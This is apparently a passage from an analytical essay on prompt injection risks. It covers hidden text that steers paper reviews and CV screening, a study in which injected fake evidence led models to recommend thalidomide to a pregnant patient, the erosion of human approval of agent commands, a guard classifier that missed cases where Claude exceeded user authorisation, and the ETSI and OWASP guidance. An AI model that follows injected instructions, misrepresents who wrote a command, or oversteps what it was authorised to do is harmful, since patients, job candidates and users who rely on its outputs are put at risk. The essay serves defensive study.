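A journal that finds a suspect passage can have the model review a second copy of the paper without it. Scores vary from run to run, so a single pair of reviews is not enough. If the standard deviation between runs is σ and the journal runs each copy *n* times, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

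SE = σ √(2 / *n*)

With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.35 points exceeds two standard errors only if *n* is at least 17, which means 34 reviews of one paper. A journal could run that many, but it hardly needs to if the passage is hidden, since the editor can delete the text and ask the author to explain it. The comparison is more useful for visible text, such as a long paragraph on the paper's importance, but someone has to suspect the paragraph first, and removing it may also remove real content. Both copies also go to the same generous reviewer, so the editor cannot tell from the comparison that both scores are too high.

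### Giving medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) describes 216 simulated conversations between a patient and a model. The tests covered 12 clinical scenarios and three small commercial models, and each combination was run three times with an attack and three times without. In the attacked conversations, software added text to the patient's third message. Some additions were tailored to the patient's condition, and others cited invented studies or guidelines. The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations and in 4 of the 108 without an attack. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the unsafe advice persisted two turns later.

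The researchers also tested three flagship models on one scenario, in which the attack promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in four. None recommended it without the attack. Five runs show that the failure is possible but give only a rough idea of how often it happens, and all three companies have since released newer models.

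The breakdown by severity contains an error. The paper reports 33 successes in 36 conversations for the most harmful scenarios and 42 in 45 for the next level down. But its table lists five scenarios at the top level and four at the next, which would make 45 conversations at the top level and 36 at the next. The labels may have been swapped, though both rates are above 90 per cent.

The study is limited as evidence about attacks on patients because the injected text was part of the patient's own message and so had the user's authority. To do this to a real patient, an attacker would need malicious code in her browser or control of software between her and the model. An attacker with that access could probably change the answer on her screen without steering the model. The results show more clearly that these models accepted fabricated medical evidence. Such evidence could also reach a model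 through a search, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

Medicine has some rules that code can enforce. A program can check every recommended drug against the patient's record and block thalidomide if she is pregnant, provided the attacker can't edit the record. The same program would probably allow another of the study's recommendations, red ginseng for diabetes, because ginseng is not a forbidden drug. The clinicians on the team rated this recommendation as moderately harmful because an ineffective treatment could delay proper care.

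In the experiment, comparing answers with and without the injected text clearly exposed the thalidomide attack. A clinic's server would have received only the altered message, so it could not have made that comparison. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* points out that instructions can also be inside images, so showing a doctor the extracted text would not reveal every attack. A doctor who reviewed each recommendation would almost certainly stop thalidomide, though she might let through a plausible but inferior treatment, especially one with a convincing citation.

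### Human approval as a boundary

The usual answer to these problems is to leave the decision to a person, and many agents ask for approval before they act. The best figures on how people respond come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent and adds that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

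Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

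If two people independently reviewed each dangerous command and each had a 13.6 per cent chance of stopping it, about 75 per cent would still get through (0.864<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.75).

The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own code. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing the prompts with its own classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, refusals fell over a session, as one would expect if the testers had stopped reading.

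The classifier is a guard model, not a deterministic check. In an earlier test, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the text of a malicious email can't reach it directly. However, it also lacks the information to trace where the agent found a value that the user never mentioned. Anthropic says the classifier does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. Judging by the experiment, ordinary review would add little, since the testers stopped only six commands that the classifier had allowed.

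Even an attentive person can judge only what the approval prompt shows. The Hacker News reports that Claude in Chrome's prompt shows that the agent is asking to click an element, but not which one or why. Coding agents give more detail, but that detail can mislead. In one of the attacks by Choi and colleagues, a developer asks the agent to apply a fix that a project's maintainer has posted. A stranger has posted a comment with a forged author line, so the agent proposes to run the stranger's command and describes it as the maintainer's fix. This explanation matches the request and is false only about who wrote the command, which the developer has no obvious reason to doubt.

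A better confirmation prompt would take such facts from a source the attacker can't write to. The software could fetch the name of the comment's author from the hosting service and display that instead of the model's description. For a payment, it could show the full account number, the document the number came from and whether the user has paid that account before.

Asking users for approval less often may help too. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. But people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so this doesn't show that they would spot a malicious one.

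### Accepting or declining the remaining risk

An organisation can start by assuming that the model has been steered and asking what the surrounding code would still let through. If *P* is the set of outputs that the code permits and *h*(*y*) is the harm that an output *y* would do, the worst permitted outcome is

max<sub>y∈P</sub> *h*(*y*)

This doesn't require estimating how likely an attack is. The contacts rule works by removing the worst outputs from *P*. When the model's judgement is the product, the organisation can't remove the harmful outputs because it needs them, so it has to reduce the harm each one can do.

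Suppose an employer receives 200 applications and interviews the 20 with the highest scores. At the rate Zhang and colleagues found, about two of the CVs would contain hidden text, and at worst they would take two places from better candidates. If the recruiters draw up the shortlist themselves and the score can only add names to it, a steered score wastes an interviewer's time but takes no one else's place. A chatbot that gives treatment advice directly to patients could do much more harm at worst, and a low average error rate would not make up for that.

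Logs help an organisation find attacks that got through. David C suggests recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so failed calls may give early warning. Steering a score produces no failed call, but if an employer later learns of a new way to hide text, it can search the logged applications for it. The main CV detector would process about 200,000 of them for around $20. The logs will contain private material, so they need protection too.

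If the worst permitted outcome is still unacceptable after these steps, the organisation should not use a model for the task. David C writes more cautiously that such a system "may not be a good use case for LLMs". The organisation can still use a model for other tasks. For example, a clinic might reject a chatbot that recommends drugs but keep one that books appointments.

A model that makes fewer mistakes than recruiters or doctors might still be an improvement. But a hidden passage that works on one employer's screening model may work at every employer that uses the same product.

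### What ETSI requires and OWASP advises

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223, 2025), a specification from the European standards body ETSI, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The requirements bind only organisations that adopt the document or must follow it under a contract or law.

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
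|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Grant the system only what it needs to function, and assess the risk | |
| Remaining threats | Developers tell the system's operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators tell users | Describe the risks, their possible effects and what to do |
| Risk tolerance | Operators apply controls in view of cost and their own tolerance for risk | Keep reviewing the system against that tolerance |
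| Human oversight | Where oversight serves as a control, build, verify and maintain technical measures to support it | Make outputs easy for people to assess |
| Logs | Record system and user actions | Analyse the records for anomalies and breaches |

An organisation could therefore comply by keeping logs that nobody reads. The oversight requirement is stricter, because a company that relies on approval prompts has to verify that they reduce the risk. It could do this as Anthropic did, by planting dangerous requests and counting how many people refuse them.

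ETSI requires AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks but acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in them despite controls. It sets no level of risk at which an organisation must decline a use. Its document mentions indirect prompt injection in the introduction but not in any provision. In December 2025 ETSI adopted a European Standard, EN 304 223, with the same provisions on these subjects, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it.

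OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications, an advisory ranking of risks with no compliance requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the 2026 edition came out on 4 August. That edition advises developers to assume that attackers will get past the model's own boundary around instructions, and to keep tools, functions and permissions to a minimum. The list covers models as components of applications, and OWASP has a separate list for agents. In September, OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard.

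Practitioners' votes determined 75 per cent of OWASP's ranking of LLM risks, and data on 6,639 incidents determined the rest, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Prompt injection came first despite few recorded incidents. OWASP attributes the low number to organisations' efforts to block such attacks. That may be part of the reason, but few incidents would also be recorded if attacks were rare or if victims did not notice them, as when a candidate loses an interview because of a hidden list of skills in someone else's application.

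The project's leaders advise developers to build the system so that when the model is fooled, "nothing important breaks". This is good advice for an assistant that might email tax documents. It is much harder to follow in hiring, where the score itself is important and the person it harms has no say in accepting the risk. Under ETSI's rules, an operator must warn users about threats that the developer could not resolve. The user of a screening system is the recruiter, so the operator does not have to warn the candidate.
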